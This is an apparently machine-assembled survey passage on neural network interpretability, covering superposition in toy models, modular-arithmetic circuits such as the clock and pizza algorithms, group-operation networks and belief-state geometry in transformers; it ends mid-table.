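A network with two dimensions and five features of varying importance stores more of the features as their sparsity S increases. When the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never represents more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

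### Three features in two dimensions

A smaller case can be worked out by hand. Put three features at 120 degrees to each other, with b = 0:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2), W₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two of these vectors is −½. If feature 1 is 1 and the others are 0, then h = W₁ and the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets both negative values to zero, so the output matches the input exactly.

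| Features on | Readouts before ReLU | Readouts after ReLU | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |

When two features are on, each halves the other's readout, and the ReLU can't restore the missing half. When all three are on, their vectors cancel and all three readouts are zero.

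Suppose each feature is on independently with probability p. The triangle's expected error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. Giving two features their own axes and always guessing the average for the third has an expected error of p(1 − p). The triangle is better whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05, its error is about 0.004, against 0.048 for the alternative. Without the ReLU, the triangle's error would be about 1.5p for rare features, which is worse than the alternative.

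The ReLU removes interference easily here because all of it is negative. In a pentagon, however, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31, so an active feature produces a false positive reading for its neighbours. The trained networks learn a slightly negative bias, which lets the ReLU remove small readings, and longer vectors, which offset the bias's effect on real readings.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the decoder part of the definition because so much depends on how the features are read back. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated class recovers each of them to a stated accuracy. The required width depends heavily on the decoder's class. A linear decoder that must work for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as k², while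 methods that search for the sparsest explanation of a vector can work with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Importance and geometry

A network with one dimension for two features can drop either feature or store both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues found that the best choice switches abruptly as the features' sparsity and relative importance change. A commenter solved this case exactly, without the bias, and found another solution when both features are important and often active, in which they point in nearly the same direction and the network confuses them.

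In larger models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the triangle this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The measured values clustered at such fractions: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for opposite pairs and ⅖ for pentagons. The training problem resembles that of placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible. The shapes sit in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape.

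Correlations between features affect which directions a network gives them. Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions where there is room, and features that never occur together get opposite ones. When there isn't room for both features in a correlated pair, the network may store only their sum, and a researcher would then find one feature where the data have two.

A network may also leave features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, with overlap between them, while other features have vectors of almost zero length. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometry, which they thought might be partly specific to the toy model.

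### Computing with shared neurons

The network described so far only stores features and reads them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing |x| exactly takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features this way. Each neuron helped compute the absolute value of just one feature when features were often active, but of many features when each was active one time in a thousand.

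Some networks make the interference between two features lopsided. A neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When B is −1, the neuron adds only ¼ to A's output, but when A is 1, it adds 4 to B's. A second neuron then suppresses B's output whenever A is active, pushing the total below zero so that the final ReLU sets it to zero.

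*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) works out how far such sharing can go for a task called the universal AND. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no features when at most s of them are on. The obvious method uses a separate neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair, which takes about m²/2 neurons in total.

Their construction connects each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two inputs in its subset are on. The average of the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B then represents "A and B". If there are ten such neurons and only A and B are on, all ten output 1, so the average is 1. If only A and another input C are on, the average should be 0, but any of the ten neurons that are also connected to C still output 1. If there is one, the average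 is 0.1 instead of 0. These errors are rare when inputs are sparse, and averaging over more neurons makes them smaller.

If each input has its own axis, then for fixed s and a permitted error of ε on every readout, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². If the inputs are already in superposition, about √m neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors. In a deep network the errors would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce these errors. Networks about m^(2/3) wide can then emulate many-layer circuits of width m on nearly all inputs that turn on only a few features at each step.

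Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the number of neurons needed. If one architecture must be able to compute any list of k pairwise ANDs, different lists need different weights. There are so many lists that describing the weights takes at least on the order of k log k bits. If the network has a constant number of layers, each an n × n matrix with a constant number of bits per weight, n must be at least on the order of √(k log k). This holds even if the network is wrong on some fraction of inputs. They also give a construction that computes any such list exactly with about √k · log k neurons, as long as only a constant number of inputs are on. The required width grows exponentially with the number of inputs that are on.

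Ignoring constant factors, computing a million ANDs therefore takes at least about 4,500 neurons, and the construction uses about 20,000. Storing a million sparse features could take as few as 20 neurons, so we can't infer much about how many features a layer can compute from how many directions fit into it. The much smaller widths for the universal AND don't contradict the lower bound, because the universal AND is one fixed task and whatever reads the layer selects the useful ANDs.

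Both results concern yes-or-no features, and they show that suitable weights exist without showing that training finds them. However, Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains the universal AND, which would give training a starting point. Their proof also means that a linear probe can find "A and B" in a layer even if nothing later in the network uses it.

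### The compressed computation dispute

A trained example would be better evidence, and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) seemed for a while to provide one. It trained a network with 50 neurons to compute ReLU(x) for 100 sparse inputs, and the network's error was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. The researchers called this compressed computation, and suspected that it might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

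*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the model's design. The model placed its inputs along random directions that were not quite perpendicular, and a skip connection carried them around the neurons to the output. This mixed the inputs, so the neurons were in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is the matrix that describes the mixing. With M set to zero, the network did no better on sparse inputs than the naive solution, whose average error is 0.083 per feature. When a network trained with M was trained further without it, its error quickly returned to the naive level. The researchers didn't fully reverse-engineer the model, but the dependence on M is hard to explain if the neurons were computing 100 functions.

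The same task does produce computation in superposition under a different loss. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the skip connection and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of the square. One error of 1 and four errors of ½ add the same amount to a squared loss, but with the fourth power the single large error adds four times as much as the four small ones combined, so ignoring half the features becomes a bad strategy. The network learned all 100 features about equally well, and the best baselines without superposition had a loss about 26 times higher.

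The network's mechanism is close to the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve sets. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature whose set was the same size, the output switched to the second feature every time. Given the sets, they could rebuild the network using just three numbers, with a loss 1.13 times that of the original.

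With the squared error, the network still found the naive solution. Whether a network computes in superposition can therefore depend on the loss, even when the task, size and sparsity are the same. Language models are trained with another loss, cross-entropy, so neither result applies directly to them. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) points out that each weight in the storage model matters for only one circuit, which is unlikely in a real network, so the storage model is also a limited guide to circuits.

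### Evidence from real models

The mixed responses of single neurons are only weak evidence of superposition in language models. Shi and colleagues note that perpendicular features can produce the same mixture without any superposition if they don't line up with the neuron axes. Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions gives more direct evidence. A language model has vectors for more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so if it represents them all, they must overlap.

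Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used superposition to explain why language models' loss falls so regularly as the models get larger, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained a version of the toy model in which some features are more frequent than others. To control how many features share dimensions, they used weight decay, a setting that shrinks or grows the weights during training.

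In weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, and the loss comes from those it leaves out. If the frequency of the i-th feature falls as 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. With α = 1.5, doubling the width lowers the loss by about 29%. In strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from interference between features. The squared overlap between many vectors packed into m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This holds for a wide range of frequency distributions.

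Four families of open language models fit the strong case, with loss falling at close to 1/m. This is good evidence that token vectors overlap heavily. Whether interference causes the scaling is less clear, because such power laws have other explanations and the toy model has no transformer layers. We can also infer little from this result about how many abstract features the middle layers hold.

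The evidence that language models compute in superposition is indirect. If a network cleans up interference, small changes to its activations should have little effect on the output until they reach a certain size. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment that found this pattern in GPT-2 small, but call it weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a newer study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which reports error correction specific to individual features in large language models.

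### Interference that geometry doesn't show

Researchers usually measure interference by the angle between two directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the angle gives only the potential for interference, and define the effective interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

Here ρ is the dot product of the two directions, π is how often both features are active, and M is the average product of their activations when they are. Two features with ρ = 0.5 that are never active together have zero effective interference. If ρ = 0.1 and the features are active together on 20% of inputs with an average product of 5, their effective interference is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if they have the same ρ but are active together on only 1% of inputs with an average product of 100, although the errors would then be rare and large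 instead of frequent and small.

Costa and Tolooshams measured the overlap between features in sparse autoencoders trained on activations of the language model Pythia-160M. The more constrained autoencoders reduced overlap mainly among features that were active together. Autoencoders with a bias, or with separate directions for reading and writing a feature, left more of this overlap. Some of the interference a researcher measures therefore comes from the autoencoder's design rather than from the language model.

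Overlap between features can also carry information. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental from structural interference. Incidental interference occurs between features such as marine biology and abstract algebra, which can share dimensions because they almost never appear together. Structural interference reflects a relation between features, as with the days of the week, which several studies have found arranged in a circle. A method that returns the days as seven separate directions would lose their order.

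### Consequences for interpretability methods

Under superposition, a neuron can appear to represent one feature when it represents several. Many neurons in the absolute-value networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly contain the main feature, and the other features show up only at lower activations, so researchers who look only at the strongest examples will miss them.

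A dictionary of features must also have more entries than the layer has dimensions. No two entries can describe the triangle, for example. We don't know how many more entries a real layer needs, because the bounds only limit what a layer could hold or compute, not what a particular layer does. A smaller description may work for a narrow set of inputs, since features that occur together tend to be perpendicular, but it would not list everything the network can represent.

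Interference can also make an absent feature appear active. If 100 features are active at strength 1, and each overlaps with the absent feature's direction by 0.1 with a random sign, together they typically shift its readout by about 1 in either direction. The feature itself would shift the readout by the same amount if it were active at strength 1. The overlaps also affect interventions, because adding one feature's direction to the activations changes the readouts of the features it overlaps with. They also made the toy models easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues found that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input did more than three times as much damage once superposition had formed.

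## Small networks trained on modular arithmetic

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again, so the answer to a + b is the remainder after dividing the sum by p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 9, and dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Networks' solutions to this task are among the most closely studied learned algorithms. Mathematicians understand the task completely and it has only p² possible inputs, so researchers can test an explanation of how a trained network works on every input.

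### Delayed generalisation

In 2022, Power and colleagues found that small transformers trained on tasks like this could fit their training examples perfectly, stay inaccurate on other inputs for a long time, and then abruptly become accurate on those as well. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and used weight decay to keep the weights small. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. Networks trained without weight decay or some other regularisation didn't grok, and there was no delay when the training set was large enough.

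### Addition on a circle

The network places each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb, and the attention and MLP layers combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

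The output weights then give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This last step is a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

For p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. They add up to 462.9, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the angle of 2. The scores are:

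| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 1 and 2 added | k = 1, 2 and 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give 2 the highest score, but its lead is only 0.38. Adding the second frequency widens the lead to about 1.6, because the two frequencies give their second-highest scores to different answers. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would give the same scores as 3, 2 and 1, so there are only three distinct frequencies here, and 56 when p = 113.

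### How Nanda and colleagues tested the account

Their main network used five of the 56 frequencies. The matrix that maps its MLP neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five. The sine or cosine of w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along those directions.

The loss rose considerably when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else. The loss was already tiny, so the size of that drop matters less than the fact that performance didn't get worse. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the step before the output, each with a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

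They then calculated two measures for earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five final frequencies are kept in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are removed. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly increase its loss.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually moved from memorised answers to the circular method. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only after the circuit had formed, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. However, both measures require knowing the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues couldn't use them to predict when a new network would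 grok.

Barez and colleagues describe a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one and weight decay favours whichever is more efficient. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, but the generalising circuit does not. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on a much smaller dataset.

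Two newer results further suggest that networks start learning the algorithm before their accuracy jumps. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined MLPs whose input weights form near-square waves, and found the right relation between the waves' phases before the networks generalised. The relation mostly held even when wrong labels in the training data prevented generalisation. Idealised networks built from the phases of these failed networks were 95.8% accurate, compared with 0.40% for the originals. But the researchers also built their knowledge of the algorithm into the idealised networks, so the result shows that the failed networks contained the phases, not that they were close to working.

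*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compared a small network's weights at different points in training, using a measure that ignores differences that don't affect the network's function. The network's frequencies settled only near the end of training, long after it had reached perfect test accuracy. A researcher who stops at perfect accuracy may therefore be describing a network that is still changing.

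### The clock and the pizza

The method that Nanda and colleagues found is now called the clock, because it adds angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks can use another method, which averages the two numbers' points on the circle. For 5 and 4 with p = 7, the average lies inside the circle at 231.4 degrees, halfway between the two points. For 0 and 2, which have the same answer, it lies in the opposite direction from the centre, at 51.4 degrees. The averages for all pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. This method is called the pizza because the regions around the lines look like slices.

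To treat opposite ends of a line alike, the network needs to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The clock instead needs to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible. The pizza's scores have an extra factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is the distance of the average from the centre. At k = 1 it is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite on the circle. The gap between the right answer and the next-best answer therefore falls from 0.34 to 0.08, while the clock's gap is 0.38 in both cases. Other frequencies can compensate, since at k = 2 the factor for 6 + 3 is 0.90.

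This difference lets researchers tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart from a network's outputs. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another with fixed, uniform attention, both with p = 59. When they kept one circle at a time in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. That network was 33% accurate with a single circle and 91% accurate with its three main circles together. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three.

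They then varied how much of the ordinary attention pattern a network kept. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to combine both methods. All the networks were trained on the same task, so knowing what a network has learned to do is not enough to tell which method it uses.

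Many networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the researchers' test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings arranged in lines or three-dimensional curves. A network that uses circles could fail the test if its main directions mix two frequencies, so these percentages probably understate how many networks use circles.

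### One algorithm behind the variants?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out the same abstract algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder restricts the number to a set of evenly spaced candidates, called a coset, and only one number in the range is in both sets.

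A prime such as 7 has no smaller factors except 1, so it has no useful cosets, but the table above shows similar sets. At k = 1, the answers with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3. At k = 2, they are 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets, and they prove that a first-layer neuron that follows a single wave is active only on an approximate coset. Clock and pizza networks compute the waves differently, but both narrow down the answer by finding what these sets have in common.

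The proposal makes a prediction about numbers of frequencies. Suppose a network draws m frequencies at random and adds their cosines. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead of 0.1m, four frequencies are enough at n = 113, and eight at n = 11,300. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In many settings, the researchers could also replace every neuron in MLPs of up to four layers with sums of sine waves and keep 100% accuracy. The later layers of transformers needed waves in a + b as well.

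McCracken and colleagues initially expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. Networks trained with n = 66 did tend to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these, alongside frequencies that don't produce exact cosets. Because of this, and because neurons with either kind of frequency behaved alike, the researchers loosened the theorem.

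Their account is compatible with that of Zhong and colleagues because the two accounts describe the network at different levels. The shared plan predicts how many frequencies to expect, but to predict that 6 + 3 will get a weaker score than 5 + 4, one still needs to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza. The noncircular networks would be a harder test of the shared plan, because its theory assumes that neurons follow waves.

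### Why training finds waves

In modular addition, adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged, and no number has a special role. Waves suit this symmetry because they place each number on a circle, where adding 1 rotates the point by a fixed angle. The symmetry makes waves convenient but doesn't explain why training would find them.

One explanation uses the margin, which is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. Doubling all the scores would double the margin, so a fair comparison holds the size of the weights fixed. Training tends toward a large margin here, as it does in Jiang and colleagues' derivation of linear representations. In the p = 7 example, if the cosines' total amplitude must be 1, a single frequency gives a margin of 0.38, two in equal amounts give 0.80, and all three in equal amounts give 1.17, the largest margin any mixture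 can reach. Each cosine adds up to zero over the seven answers, so if the right answer scores 1, the six wrong ones average −1/6, and the margin is largest when all six have the same score.

This calculation assumes that the network uses waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that maximising the margin requires them, for networks with one hidden layer and neurons that square their input. In the maximum-margin solution, each neuron has a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

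The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer MLPs learn all the frequencies when each number has its own input, but only a handful when the network also learns an embedding or has a second hidden layer. They don't know why. The margin argument therefore explains why networks learn waves better than it explains how many they learn. It also covers only the solution that training should reach, not how training gets there.

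Two papers try to explain how training leads to these frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how well its phases are aligned, so the random starting weights determine which frequencies a particular network uses. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theory begins by writing the weights as waves, which presupposes that waves matter. It tries instead to derive the waves from the training data, using the leading terms of the gradient.

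### From clocks to permutations

A group is a set of things, such as rotations, that can be combined in pairs and undone. Numbers under modular addition form a group, and so do the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining means doing one rearrangement after another. The order of rearrangements affects the result, which makes them a harder test of whether symmetry predicts the structure a network learns.

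*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the clock to any finite group. Each group element a can be represented by a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock's score.

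"A Toy Model of Universality" studies networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. In the main network, the traces of two irreducible representations, which write each rearrangement as a matrix, explained 85% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to over 7. The paper reports the same algorithm across seven groups and two architectures, but networks with different random starts learned different representations.

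In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the one-dimensional case that records whether a rearrangement is odd or even. Nearly every neuron took a few discrete values that matched cosets of the group. One typical neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. It receives one number for where the first rearrangement sends object 1, and another for which place the second sends to place 5. The numbers cancel if these are the same place, so a nonzero sum means object 1 ends up somewhere else. A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs other neurons to detect those cases.

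This account predicts that replacing each ReLU with an absolute value will lower the loss, and it did. Stander and colleagues also showed that the scores would correlate with Chughtai and colleagues' traces even if the network only counted shared cosets. Most of the original evidence therefore fitted both theories.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of single neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, a network learns a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only reorder. For five objects, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This explains why networks in the earlier results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The more common one needs five vectors and at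 least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from it. Wherever the idealised network scores the right answer above every other answer by more than that difference, the real network must also be right. For 45 of 100 networks, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. A proof built on the coset explanation gave no accuracy guarantee for any network, but this is weak evidence against cosets, because the proof's bound may have been looser than necessary. More worryingly for interpretability, Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation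 can't be right, and the results still seemed to support it.

Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. McCracken and colleagues nevertheless conjecture from the coset results that networks will learn approximate cosets for every group, though they didn't test the groups between modular addition and rearrangements. Representation theory has been a better general guide. Wu and colleagues report that Morwani and colleagues' margin argument also yields the features that Chughtai and colleagues observed, again for neurons that square their input. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis of training itself to arbitrary finite groups.

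### Multiplying long numbers

Ordinary multiplication has no wrap-around symmetry that a network could exploit, and carries make it difficult. For 47 × 36, the units column gives 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. The tens column gives 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, so we write 9 and carry 4. The hundreds column gives 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, so the answer is 1,692. With longer numbers, a middle digit depends on many pairs of digits and on carries from every column to its right.

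Small transformers learn the digits of a product in a different order from the one people use to compute them. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) finds that they learn each digit of the answer semi-independently when multiplying by a single digit. For 40-digit numbers multiplied by one digit, *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that they learn the answer from both ends at once, whatever order they write the digits in. A likely reason is that a carry often depends on only a digit or two. In 6,583 × 4, the 5 alone determines that the carry into the thousands is 2. A digit or two is enough less often when both numbers are long.

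In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training, which failed, with implicit chain-of-thought, a training method that worked. They reverse-engineered the successful network and found that its attention heads store products of digit pairs at earlier positions and retrieve them to compute later digits. When they also trained a transformer to predict the running sum (42, 49 and 16 in the small example), it learned multiplication without implicit chain-of-thought.

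The format of the problem may also matter. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on pairs of four-digit numbers, without written intermediate steps, and credits separators with making the carry learnable. This weakens any conclusion that transformers in general lack a mechanism for carries.

### What does not carry over to text

Researchers studying modular addition have advantages that they don't have with language models. They can run every input, the network has only one task, and a mathematical theory of the task suggests which features to look for. Two teams with all these advantages still disagreed about the same networks. The theory is also little help when nobody knows the symmetries of the task, which is the case for most of what a model learns from text.

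The arithmetic networks were also under little pressure to use the same neuron for several features. Nanda and colleagues' network had 512 neurons for five frequencies, and most neurons handled just one. We can't infer from this that features will be equally easy to separate in a language model, where many features share neurons. We also shouldn't expect grokking to look the same in language models, because they train on far more varied data and don't usually repeat a small training set thousands of times.

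A language model may also do arithmetic differently from a small network trained only on sums. Finding that its number embeddings form a circle wouldn't be enough to identify its algorithm, because the clock and pizza algorithms both start from that circle.

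## Tests in which the hidden variables behind the data are known

In modular addition, the input determines the answer, but text usually leaves something to infer, such as the topic or the writer's mood. A good predictor has to revise its guess as more words come in. Researchers can study this inference by generating training data from a process whose hidden variables they chose. They then know what an ideal predictor would infer after every token, and can check whether a trained network's activations contain that inference.

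### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and an observer sees only the tokens. Many of the experiments use a family of three-state models called Mess3. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token matched to its current state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

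The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. Take x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. Before any token, each state has probability 1/3, and after one A the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the next token is B. The process may have moved in between, which changes the probabilities to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The three states emit B with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and multiplying gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052. Dividing by their sum, 0.304, gives the new belief state: 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. In general, if η is the old belief state and x is the new token,

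η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state and emitting x, and multiplying by **1** adds up the entries.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner, and a sequence of tokens applies these maps one after another. The belief states for all possible sequences therefore form a fractal of copies within copies.

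### The fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would reproduce this arrangement in its activations. They trained one on Mess3 sequences and used linear regression to look for the belief states in its 64-dimensional residual stream. They found a plane where the fractal appeared in fine detail.

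Regression on that many dimensions might produce almost any shape, so they ran controls. When they shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture or the starting weights.

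A belief state can contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. Consider a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. After "01", an observer who has seen nothing else knows that a random bit comes next, followed by a 0. After "10", the 0 could be either the random bit or the fixed one. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities for later tokens differ.

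Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that emits two random bits, then their XOR, and starts again. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The whole geometry appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers, probably because the last layers can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token.

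A recurrent network has to keep this information to predict optimally, because its state is its only record of the past. The theoretical argument is weaker for a transformer, which can attend to earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. So training tends to produce the linear geometry, but good prediction doesn't require it. They did not test whether the trained network uses the belief states it represents.

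### How attention constrains the update

Bayesian updating is sequential, since each step starts from the result of the last. An attention layer processes all positions at once and can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief updating should look like under this restriction. Each token contributes a separate correction to the starting belief, as if it were the only token seen:

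belief = starting belief + Σ [belief given that token alone − starting belief].

Older tokens matter less because the hidden state may have changed since. In Mess3, each step multiplies a correction by 1 − 3x, which is 0.55 here. An A just seen adds 0.267 to the probability of state 1, but an A seen one step earlier adds 0.147.

| Tokens seen | Exact belief state | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
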